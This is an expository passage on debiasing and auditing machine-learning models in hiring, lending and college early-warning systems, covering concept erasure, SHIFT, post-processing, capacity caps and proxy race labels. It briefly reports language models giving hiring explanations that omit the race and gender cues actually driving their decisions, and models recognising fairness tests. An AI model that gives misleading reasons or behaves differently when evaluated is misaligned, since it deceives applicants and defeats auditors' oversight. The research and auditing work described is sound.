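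Anti-bias instructions had looked more promising in earlier studies, which used short, artificial prompts. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested them under more realistic conditions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave models the same CV under names that suggested a Black or white, male or female applicant, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions, from a brief reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement of fair hiring principles.

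With simple prompts, the racial and gender gaps in interview rates were close to zero. When Karvonen and Marks added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female applicants. The racial gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11. The gaps remained about the same size after passages praising diversity were deleted from the company description.

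Asking models for reasons did not solve the problem either. Three commercial models stopped favouring Black applicants when they had to explain their decisions, but the gap returned when the prompt also asked for the top 10% of applicants. None of the explanations mentioned race or gender. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted "Tamika Williams" for her long experience and leadership, and rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same CV, partly for lacking experience at modern technology companies. An employer that passed on this explanation would not be telling Baker why he was rejected, which would defeat the purpose of a right to reasons.

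### Erasing group membership from the representation

An instruction leaves the information in the model. Concept erasure tries to remove it from the representation before a classifier makes a decision. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. Let the vector x be the representation of one text. The developer trains a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in x by a weight and adds up the results, to predict gender. If w is the vector of weights, the developer then replaces x with

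x′ = x − (w·x / ‖w‖²) w

This makes w·x′ zero for everyone, so the classifier can no longer distinguish men from women. A new classifier may still predict gender from another combination of the numbers, so the developer trains one on the edited vectors and repeats the step. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 300 rounds of this on representations from BERT, an early language model.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing the direction between the two groups' average vectors, in a single step, worked about as well against linear classifiers as 35 rounds of INLP. *LEACE* (2023) proved that no linear classifier can predict the group better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average vector.

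One half of the proof shows that if both groups have the same average vector, a linear classifier does no better than it would by giving everyone the same answer. The classifier's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average vector, so the two groups get the same average output. Under the usual (convex) measures of error, variation around that average can only increase the expected error.

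The LEACE method equalises the averages while changing the vectors as little as possible. With two groups, its formula can be written as

x′ = x − k(x) δ, where k(x) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

Here δ is A's average vector minus B's, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. The quantity k(x) measures how much a text resembles those from A rather than B. If the groups are equally large, k(x) averages ½ in A and −½ in B. Suppose each representation has only two numbers, which average (6, 2) in A and (4, 3) in B. Then δ = (2, −1), and the edit moves A's average to (6, 2) − ½(2, −1) = (5, 2.5) and B's to (4, 3) + ½(2, −1) = (5, 2.5).

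The developer needs group labels to calculate δ, but not to edit a new applicant's CV, because the formula is the same for everyone. LEACE is therefore a kind of disparate learning process. It has the same weakness as other such processes, because its correction depends on k(x), which is in effect a guess at the applicant's group.

### What erasure does to outcomes

If a linear model scores applicants by w·x′ + b, its average score for a group is the dot product of w and the group's average vector, plus b. LEACE makes the average vectors equal across groups, so the average scores are equal too, whatever the model predicts.

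Two groups with the same average score can still have different approval rates. Suppose half of group A's applicants score 40 and half score 80, while everyone in group B scores 60. Both groups average 60, but a cut-off of 70 approves half of A and nobody in B, and a cut-off of 50 approves half of A and everyone in B.

Complete erasure would go further by making x′ statistically independent of group, so any classifier that used only x′ would meet demographic parity. A rule that the representation must contain no information about group therefore imposes an outcome requirement, even though it sounds like a process requirement. Adversarial debiasing for demographic parity trains the model toward the same independence.

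Linear methods leave much of the information about a protected attribute available to nonlinear classifiers. When Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting it fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85%. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents a method designed to defeat nonlinear classifiers too, and tracks how much useful information is lost during erasure.

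The conflict between demographic parity and equalised odds also applies to erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for linear scores. In the lending example, 60% of A and 40% of B would repay. Suppose a score averages 70 for people who would repay and 30 for people who would default, in both groups. The overall average is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54 in A and 46 in B. LEACE does not allow this 8-point difference, so a score that still predicts repayment must treat the groups differently, for example by giving people in B 8 points more than people in A with the same repayment outcome.

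He and colleagues propose an alternative, TC-LEACE, which equalises the groups' averages separately among people who would repay and people who would default. This is a version of equalised odds for averages, and it keeps the difference that follows from base rates. On hospital chest X-rays, where chest tubes were strongly associated with the diagnosis, TC-LEACE recovered most of the predictive performance that LEACE had lost. They tested it on images, so its value for CVs is still uncertain.

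In a standard test for text, a classifier predicts each person's profession from a short biography. The public dataset contains almost 400,000 biographies. The gap in the table is the root mean square, across 28 professions, of the difference between men's and women's true positive rates.

| Method, on BERT representations | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 |
| LEACE | 79.3% → 77.3% | 0.198 → 0.084 |
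| LEACE, with the profession classifier refitted | 79.3% → 78.1% | 0.198 → 0.158 |

Refitting the classifier after LEACE brought back most of the gap. This is probably because LEACE equalises the averages of all men and all women, but not those of, for example, male and female nurses, so a refitted classifier can use the differences that remain within a profession. INLP did better, probably because Ravfogel and colleagues trained each gender classifier on people from a single profession.

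Erasure also did better than redaction. In an ordinary classifier using word vectors, the gap in each profession had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in it. In earlier work, removing names and pronouns had reduced this correlation to 0.71. INLP reduced it to 0.43 with the names and pronouns still in the text.

### Removing only what is irrelevant to the task

Erasure removes whatever differs on average between the groups, including skills that matter for the job. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses. Because gender and profession are perfectly correlated in these records, applying LEACE to gender would also remove all linear information about profession.

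Their method, SHIFT, relies on a person's judgement instead. It requires a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the representation down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often tell what a feature stands for. SHIFT has four steps.

1. The developer calculates which features contribute most to the classifier's predictions.
2. A person looks at the texts that activate each of these features and decides whether it is relevant to the task.
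3. The developer sets the irrelevant features to zero.
4. The developer can then retrain the classifier on the same records.

The classifier relied on 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated words in women's biographies. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, agreement with gender is how often the classifier answered "professor" for a man or "nurse" for a woman, so 50% means its answers were unrelated to gender.

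| Classifier | Correct profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy in the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced records | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced records, without using gender labels to choose the features. Using labels to find the 55 features most responsible for predicting gender gave the same overall accuracy, but only 62.9% accuracy in the group with the worst results. A method that chooses features without labels is attractive where the law restricts collecting such labels, although an employer would still need some to test the result.

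This makes SHIFT a process method in a way that LEACE is not. If more of the women than the men in a pool of biographies were nurses, SHIFT would let the classifier predict "nurse" more often for women. SHIFT resembles path-specific counterfactual fairness, in which someone decides which effects of group membership are acceptable, and it raises the same difficulty. Reviewers might disagree, for example, about whether a feature for caring language is relevant to nursing or a stereotype.

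The evidence is also narrow, because the model had only 70 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the task had only two professions. The autoencoders left 1% to 15% of the variation in the representation unexplained, and nobody can inspect that part. Later work has made the method more practical. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated it to score autoencoders, and *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the biographies task with fewer features and much less computing time.

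### Editing a model that makes hiring decisions

When a language model answers "yes" or "no" itself, the representation passes through many nonlinear layers before the answer comes out. LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers, so it does not extend to that answer. Karvonen and Marks therefore edited the representation at every layer and for every token (a word or part of a word). For race, they took the difference between the average representations of texts about Black and white people, rescaled it, and called the resulting direction u. They then replaced each vector v with

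v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If those averages are 3 and 1, everyone gets a value of 2. They did the same for gender.

The directions came from short synthetic scenarios, but the edit still worked on real CVs in all four open models. It reduced the gaps to below 1 percentage point in most cases and below 2.5 in all. It also worked when the only clue to an applicant's race was membership of an alumni group for a historically Black college such as Howard or a mostly white one such as Georgetown. Redaction handles this case badly because employers usually want to know where an applicant studied.

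The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. It also changed overall acceptance rates. With realistic prompts, Gemma-3 12B's rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, while Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but Gemma's rise of 13.5 points is more than closing a 12-point gap would require. The edit probably made Gemma more lenient in general, so an employer would have to check the edited model's overall acceptance rate as well as whom it accepts.

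### What an employer can prove

The usual evidence is a name-swap audit like the one Karvonen and Marks ran. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications to real job postings, with one distinctively Black and one distinctively white name in each pair. Only pairs with different decisions carry information about the gap. GPT-3.5, from 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 510/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such an imbalance:

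χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 186

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. No later model significantly favoured white names. Most favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, and most of those tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Favouring Black names or women is also disparate treatment under American law.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even less in five newer models. Across 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant gap after correction for multiple testing. But they used minimal prompts, and Karvonen and Marks had found that gaps could appear only after they added details about the employer. An employer should therefore audit the exact prompt it uses.

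An audit also has to disguise the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same profile under four names side by side, the models ranked all four equally every time, and usually identified the request as a fairness test when asked. They also gave equal ranks to profiles that differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't show whether the models use race. In disguised rankings, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference did. Vohra and Ravikiran recommend testing several question formats, checking that each group gets equally strong applications, and planting a known disparity to confirm that the audit can detect one.

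A result that isn't statistically significant is weak evidence of fairness if the audit is small. Suppose an employer tests 1,000 pairs, and the model favours the white-named applicant in 12 and the Black-named applicant in 8. The gap is 0.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.5 to 1.3, so the employer can rule out a gap of 2 points but not a gap of 1 point.

A model that passes a name-swap audit meets a limited process requirement. This requirement is closer to blindness than to counterfactual fairness, because the audit leaves the rest of the CV the same. The audit also doesn't test the model's reasoning. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found little average discrimination when a model matched freelancers to projects, but the model gave signs of productivity different weight for different groups. To measure outcomes, which the audit doesn't do, the employer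 needs selection rates among real applicants.

The evidence that a method worked therefore has to match the requirement. For erasure, a developer might train a classifier to predict group from the edited representations and report that it does no better than chance. He et al. point out that LEACE guarantees this result for linear classifiers on the data used to fit it, so the developer has to test on new data, using both linear and nonlinear classifiers.

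| Method | Requirement it can serve | Evidence an employer could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Blindness to the details removed | Share of identifiers removed, and a failed attempt to recover group from the remaining text |
| Instruction in the prompt | None reliably | Name-swap audit of every prompt in use |
| INLP or LEACE | Equal average scores from a linear model | Average scores by group for new applicants |
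| Complete erasure | Demographic parity | Selection rates by group |
| TC-LEACE | An approximation to equalised odds | True and false positive rates by group |
| SHIFT | No use of features judged irrelevant | List of removed features with reasons, and accuracy by group on balanced records |
| Editing at every layer | Same decision whatever the name suggests | Disguised name-swap audit of the edited model |

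## Which practical limits on deployment narrow the choice further?

An organisation may be unable to use a debiasing method even when the law permits it. The organisation may not control its model, may have a fixed number of places to fill, may have to give reasons for each decision, or may lack records of people's group membership.

### A model bought from a vendor

Colleges, employers and public bodies often buy a finished model. The vendor usually shows the customer the scores but not the training data or the model's workings, so the customer can adjust only the outputs. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, tested how much a customer can achieve this way. They used records of 168,550 students at a public Ontario college. The college has an early-warning system that predicts whether new students will complete their programmes, so that advisors can contact those at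 risk.

The researchers couldn't run their tests on the vendor's model, so they trained a replica of the same general type on the college's records and treated it as if it were locked. They then applied six post-processing methods to its scores for 42,138 students held out of training. Before any correction, the replica predicted success for 91.6% of international students and 75.6% of domestic students, a gap of 16 percentage points. A negative gap in the table favours domestic students.

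| Method | Predictions changed, correcting for gender | Predictions changed, correcting for residency | Residency gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common threshold, retuned | 942 | 942 | 12.2 |
| Separate calibration for each group | 0 | 0 | 16.0 |
| Reject option | 1,688 | 1,141 | 20.8 |
| Bias scores | 4,842 | 76 | 15.6 |
| Counterfactual correction | 0 | 706 | 20.0 |
| Group-specific thresholds | 14,329 | 15,485 | −3.4 |

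The counterfactual correction normally uses the model's prediction for the same student as if they belonged to another group. A locked model can't provide that prediction, so the researchers trained a simple substitute model on the college's own data.

Both this method and the reject option depend on which group is labelled disadvantaged, and the researchers' code selected the smallest group. The college has fewer international students than domestic ones, so international students got the favourable corrections even though the model already predicted success for a larger share of them. A customer could avoid this mistake by specifying the disadvantaged group. When McConvey and colleagues chose the group with the lower predicted success rate, the reject option narrowed the gap to 8.6 points, but the counterfactual correction changed no predictions.

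Which group needed help is also debatable. If the model wrongly predicts that a student will succeed, no advisor contacts them. This happened to 56% of the international students who did not complete their programmes, compared with 44% of the domestic ones. By this measure, international students were already worse off before the counterfactual correction, which raised their rate to 77%.

The bias-score method flips predictions that it estimates to be biased. For gender, it almost eliminated the 3.5-point gap in true positive rates. But the model then missed 84% of struggling women, up from 56%, and 73% of struggling men, up from 41%. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for a correction that improves the figure on a dashboard while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse.

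The group-specific thresholds came closest to demographic parity, but they flagged about half of all students, up from about 18%. With 15 advisors and 3,000 new students, each advisor would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. The number flagged rose because the researchers chose to predict success for 50% of each group. A target of 82%, the model's original overall rate, would have equalised the groups' rates without flagging more students.

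A customer may also find that a published method doesn't fit its data. The researchers rejected a seventh method because it accepts only two groups and would have taken months to run. Documentation often doesn't clearly state which group divisions a method accepts. Defrance and colleagues could not find this information stated clearly for 11 of the 13 methods they checked in IBM's AIF360 toolkit.

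A customer using a vendor's locked model cannot apply reweighing, relabelling, reductions, adversarial debiasing or any search that trains new candidates. It can still move the common threshold or apply a group-specific correction, though the law forbids most such corrections for race and sex in hiring and lending. If it holds the applicants' data, it can also add a blind correction to the vendor's score. Before signing the contract, a customer can ask for the right to audit the model and have it retrained.

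### A fixed number of places

When an organisation has a fixed number of loans, beds or interviews, approving one more person means refusing someone else. *Software Fairness Dilemma* found that debiasing on tabular data tends to work this way even without a fixed limit, lowering selection rates for the most privileged group and raising them for the least privileged.

Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, propose a way to choose one common threshold under a cap. The organisation first finds the threshold that minimises

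loss = α × FNR + β × FPR + γ × gap

where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates, and the gap is the difference between the groups' true positive rates. The weights α, β and γ express how much the organisation cares about each. It then finds the threshold that exactly fills its places and uses whichever of the two is higher.

Suppose a training programme has room for a quarter of its applicants, and a quarter of them score above 62%. If the loss is lowest at a threshold of 45%, the programme still uses 62%, because it doesn't have room for everyone above 45%. A larger fairness weight γ might move the preferred threshold to 40% or 55%, but the programme would still use 62%. The weight changes the threshold it uses only if it pushes the preferred threshold above 62%, and then the programme narrows the gap by leaving places empty.

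Singh and colleagues tested the rule on three datasets, with selection capped at 25% of people. The cap determined the threshold in 80.8% of 9,000 configurations. The table shows the results from their main comparison.

| Dataset | Groups compared | True positive rate | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Women and men | 70.2% | 25.4 points |
| COMPAS | African American defendants and others | 40.9% | 31.7 points |
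| Diabetes | People aged 80 or over and younger people | 43.5% | 0.9 points |

Choosing a quarter of people at random would give a true positive rate of about 25%, so the common threshold makes good use of limited places. But it leaves large gaps in two of the three datasets. On COMPAS, giving the gap more weight reduced it from 19.5 to 16.4 points, averaged over the other settings, while the true positive rate fell from 32.5% to 26.2%.

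Singh and colleagues also conclude that standard fairness criteria become nearly useless under a cap. Their demographic-parity rule had a true positive rate of only 0.6% on the diabetes data, and their equalised-odds rule did no better than chance on any dataset. These baselines seem unusually weak. The demographic-parity rule selected only 0.9% of people there, leaving nearly all the places empty. A programme that took the highest-scoring quarter of each group would satisfy demographic parity, fill every place, and do much better than chance if the scores were any good. Singh and colleagues exclude this option for legal reasons, because it needs group-specific thresholds. Their results therefore don't show that parity itself is incompatible with limited places.

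Adding places helped more than adjusting the weights. When the cap rose from 10% to 40%, the average true positive rate rose from 25.5% to 68.2%, and the average gap fell from 14.2 to 10.8 points.

A cap on approvals rules out methods that narrow a gap only by approving more people. The organisation can still use reweighing, reductions or adversarial debiasing if it then resets the threshold to fit the number of places. A search among blind models works well under a cap because the organisation can compare models at the same number of approvals, as with the two lending models that each approve 930 people. The organisation can also take the top share of each group where the law allows it, as US federal law appears to for older workers.

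### Reasons for the person affected

US lenders must tell applicants which factors led to a refusal, which is difficult if the correction is random. In the lending example, equalised-odds post-processing refuses a random 11.3% of the approved applicants in group A, about 63 people. The reason for each refusal is that the applicant belongs to A and lost a draw. A letter citing the applicant's income would be misleading, because other people in A with the same income got loans. The real reason also gives the applicant nothing to correct or improve before applying again.

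A lottery can be defensible, as when a school with too many equally qualified applicants openly gives them all the same chance. The lender's draw is harder to defend because only approved applicants in A risk losing a loan through it. Reductions can produce a milder version of the problem, since the finished classifier often picks one of several models at random for each applicant. Feature attribution can explain the chosen model's decision, but it can't give a rejected applicant a good reason why the lender didn't use another model that would have approved the loan. The lender could use one of the models for everyone, but that model might not meet the fairness limit.

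Franks and Miroshnikov (2025), in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*, developed a correction without randomness at the lender Discover Financial Services. It starts with a finished model f and subtracts a weighted sum of simple functions of the applicant's data:

new score = f(x) − θ₀ − θ₁w₁(x) − … − θₘwₘ(x)

The functions w can be the inputs themselves, the decision trees inside the model or the model's own attributions. The lender chooses the weights θ to minimise

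prediction error + ω × bias

where ω sets the strength of the fairness term. Bias here can be the gap in approval rates averaged over all possible thresholds, which is useful when the lender hasn't yet decided where to set the threshold. The lender needs group labels to choose the weights but not to score an applicant. If the original model was blind, the correction is therefore a disparate learning process, with the usual drawbacks.

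The correction is easy to explain because common attribution methods are additive. Each input's attribution under the new model is its attribution under the old model minus its share of the correction. The earlier lender's formula is 50 + 4I + 2J + I×J, where I is income and J is time in the job, both measured from the average. An applicant with I = −2 and J = 1 scores 42, and SHAP attributes −9 points to income and +1 to time in the job. If the lender subtracts 1.5 × I from everyone's score to narrow the gap between groups, this applicant's score rises to 45 and the attribution for income becomes −6. The score is still below the threshold of 60, so the lender refuses the loan and can truthfully give low income as the main reason.

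Franks and Miroshnikov compared several versions on three public datasets, and none was best everywhere. Adjusting the model's trees worked well on the Adult data but did worst on a bank's marketing data, where only 2,261 of 41,188 people were in the protected age group. The adjustment had fitted noise in the recorded outcomes, and it improved when the researchers kept the new scores close to the original model's instead of refitting them to the outcomes. The experiments measured bias and predictive performance, so they don't show whether applicants would find the explanations useful.

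An applicant whom a lender's old model would have approved may also want to know why the new one rejects them. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that seeks the most accurate model that meets a fairness target and changes at most a share p of the old model's decisions. The method also describes the differences between the two models in terms people can understand, and the new model doesn't need the protected attribute to make decisions. In the paper's experiments, the method matched other debiasing methods on fairness and accuracy while changing fewer predictions.

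Di Gennaro and colleagues also prove that the fastest way to raise the selection-rate ratio is either only to add approvals in one group or only to remove them in the other. The example lender could reach the four-fifths benchmark by approving 78 more people in B or by refusing 98 more in A. The first option changes fewer decisions, but the lender must fund 78 more loans. The proof doesn't cover accuracy, so the option with fewer changes may lead to more mistakes.

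A duty to give reasons therefore rules out, in practice, randomised equalised-odds corrections and reductions that pick a model at random for each applicant. It still permits any blind model that always gives the same answer to the same inputs, whether the lender built it by reweighing, adversarial debiasing, a search over candidate models or an adjustment after training. Group-specific thresholds can also satisfy the duty, but only if the lender discloses that group affected the result.

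### Missing or inferred group labels

Many organisations, including most US lenders outside the mortgage market, lack the group labels that debiasing usually requires. Even where the law allows organisations to collect these labels, the records may be incomplete. Only 47% of student records at the Ontario college showed whether the student was the first in their family to attend college, so McConvey and colleagues could not test that attribute.

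The usual substitute is an estimate from names and addresses. US bank examiners' guidelines call for them to consider such methods when they look for gaps in approval rates, as *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) notes. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines two sets of census figures. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the chance of belonging to group r is

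P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

where the sum runs over all groups r′. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are in B and 60% are in A, and that a member of B is four times as likely as a member of A to live in the applicant's area. The chance that the applicant is in B is (0.4 × 4) / (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1), or 73%.

The formula assumes that, within a group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) points out that this is often false, because relatives who share a surname may live near each other. *STRATA* (2025) reports that studies often put the method's overall accuracy in the low to mid 80s per cent, and that the method often misclassifies members of racial minorities in affluent areas as white.

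Accuracy of 80% sounds good enough for an audit, but it can hide much of a gap. The example lender approves 56% of A and 37% of B. Suppose its labels are wrong for a random 20% of each group. The people labelled A are then 80% A and 20% B, and their approval rate is

0.8 × 56% + 0.2 × 37% = 52.2%

By the same calculation, the people labelled B have an approval rate of 40.8%. The measured gap is 11.4 points instead of 19, and the measured selection-rate ratio is 0.78 instead of 0.66. Xin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for the regressions auditors use, where each estimated group effect becomes a weighted mixture of the true effects.

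Errors that aren't random can exaggerate a gap instead. Suppose the only errors are 200 members of B in affluent areas who are labelled A, and the lender approves 120 of them. The 800 people still labelled B have an approval rate of 31%, and the 1,200 labelled A have a rate of 57%, so the measured gap is 25 points. Xin and colleagues found distortions in both directions when they compared estimated race with self-reported race in North Carolina voter records linked to car insurance prices. *STRATA* cites a study of small-business lending in which errors of this kind biased the measured approval gap by up to 43%.

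Wrong group labels also weaken the correction. If the example lender reweighs its records using group labels of which a random 20% are wrong, the weights equalise weighted repayment rates between the labelled groups, but the gap between the real groups falls only from 20 points to 13. An auditor who uses the same labels would find no gap and conclude that the reweighing had worked.

Missing group labels may do less damage than wrong ones. *FairSplit* (2026) tested a training method on photographs of faces, where the gap in favourable predictions was 52.8 points without correction. With the method, the gap was 28.0 points when 30% of the group labels were missing and 53.1 points when 30% were wrong. This suggests leaving out people whose group is uncertain instead of guessing their group. However, those people may differ from the rest. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data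 Is Incomplete?* (2025) warns that labels can be missing more often in some groups than in others, and that missing labels can change both the measured gap and the correction an organisation chooses.

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) also describes a method for correcting models without any labels or retraining. On another test with photographs of faces, it raised accuracy in the worst-served group from 43.4% to 53.8%. Methods that used group labels and retrained the model reached 81% to 89%, though some of this difference comes from the retraining.

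Without group labels or estimates of them, an organisation can't reweigh or relabel its records, use reductions or adversarial debiasing, set group-specific thresholds, or choose the fairest model from a search. It can still correct unreliable outcome data, remove inputs that have no business purpose and redact names. It can also run name-swap audits, because the auditor chooses the names and doesn't need to know the real applicants' groups. Estimated labels make reweighing and searches possible, though the organisation should test the result on some people whose group it knows. They are a poor basis for group-specific thresholds, where a wrong label can lead directly to an applicant being refused a loan.
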